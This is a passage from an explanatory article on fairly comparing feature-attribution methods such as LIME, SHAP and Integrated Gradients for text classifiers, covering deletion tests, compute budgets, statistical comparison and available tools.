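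Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Twelve words can be removed in 479 million orders, although a program that stores its results needs to run the model on only 4,096 masked texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. With a beam of five orders, a 100-token text took about a minute on an A100 and a 512-token text about ten minutes. News articles needed a beam of 1,000, and the researchers couldn't establish why. At the same rate, a typical article of 37 words would take nearly half an hour.

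### A fair comparison

A team choosing a method for its own classifier can avoid most of these problems by fixing the conditions in advance:

1. Explain the same output with every method, for the class that the classifier predicted. Use that output in the deletion test too. Log-odds are preferable for confident predictions.
2. Score the same units. If the units are words, remove whole words in LIME and SHAP, and sum the token scores from Integrated Gradients.
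3. Choose one replacement, such as [MASK], for LIME, SHAP, the baseline of Integrated Gradients and the test. Then repeat the test with actual deletion. If the order of the methods changes, report both results.
4. Give the methods equal computation. A budget of 500 ordinary model calls allows LIME 500 copies, PartitionExplainer a limit of 500, and Integrated Gradients about 165 steps, if a gradient call takes as long as three ordinary ones. Add a second, larger budget to find out whether a method lost only because it had too few samples.
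5. Score at least ten random rankings of each text and report their average, as DeYoung and colleagues do.
6. Report comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the same percentages and the same rounding for every method. Keep agreement with people in a separate table.
7. Compare the methods text by text. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts, 400 texts give a standard error of 0.01, so an average gap of 0.005 means nothing.

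The sixth step has to account for whether each word supports or opposes the predicted class. Comprehensiveness assumes that the top-ranked words support it, but the gradient norm is unsigned and may rank "dull" near the top for a positive review. Removing "dull" raises the probability of the positive class, which lowers the comprehensiveness score. A low score therefore doesn't show that the gradient norm missed the important words.

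The test takes little time. Computing two measures at five percentages each takes ten model calls per ranking. Testing three methods and ten random rankings therefore takes 130 calls per text, or 52,000 for 400 texts. At 17 milliseconds per call, that is about 15 minutes. Running LIME on the same texts with its default of 5,000 copies per text would take more than nine hours.

Several tools cover parts of this procedure. ferret calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency for several methods on one model and reports agreement with human highlights separately. DeYoung and colleagues provide the seven datasets and code for their measures, and Atanasova and colleagues have published code for their masking test. Edin and colleagues offer a Python package with the raw score, the exact rescaled score and the beam-search version, along with tools for estimating the beam size a given model and dataset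 need. The user still has to match the units, replacements and computation, because the default settings of LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ in all three.
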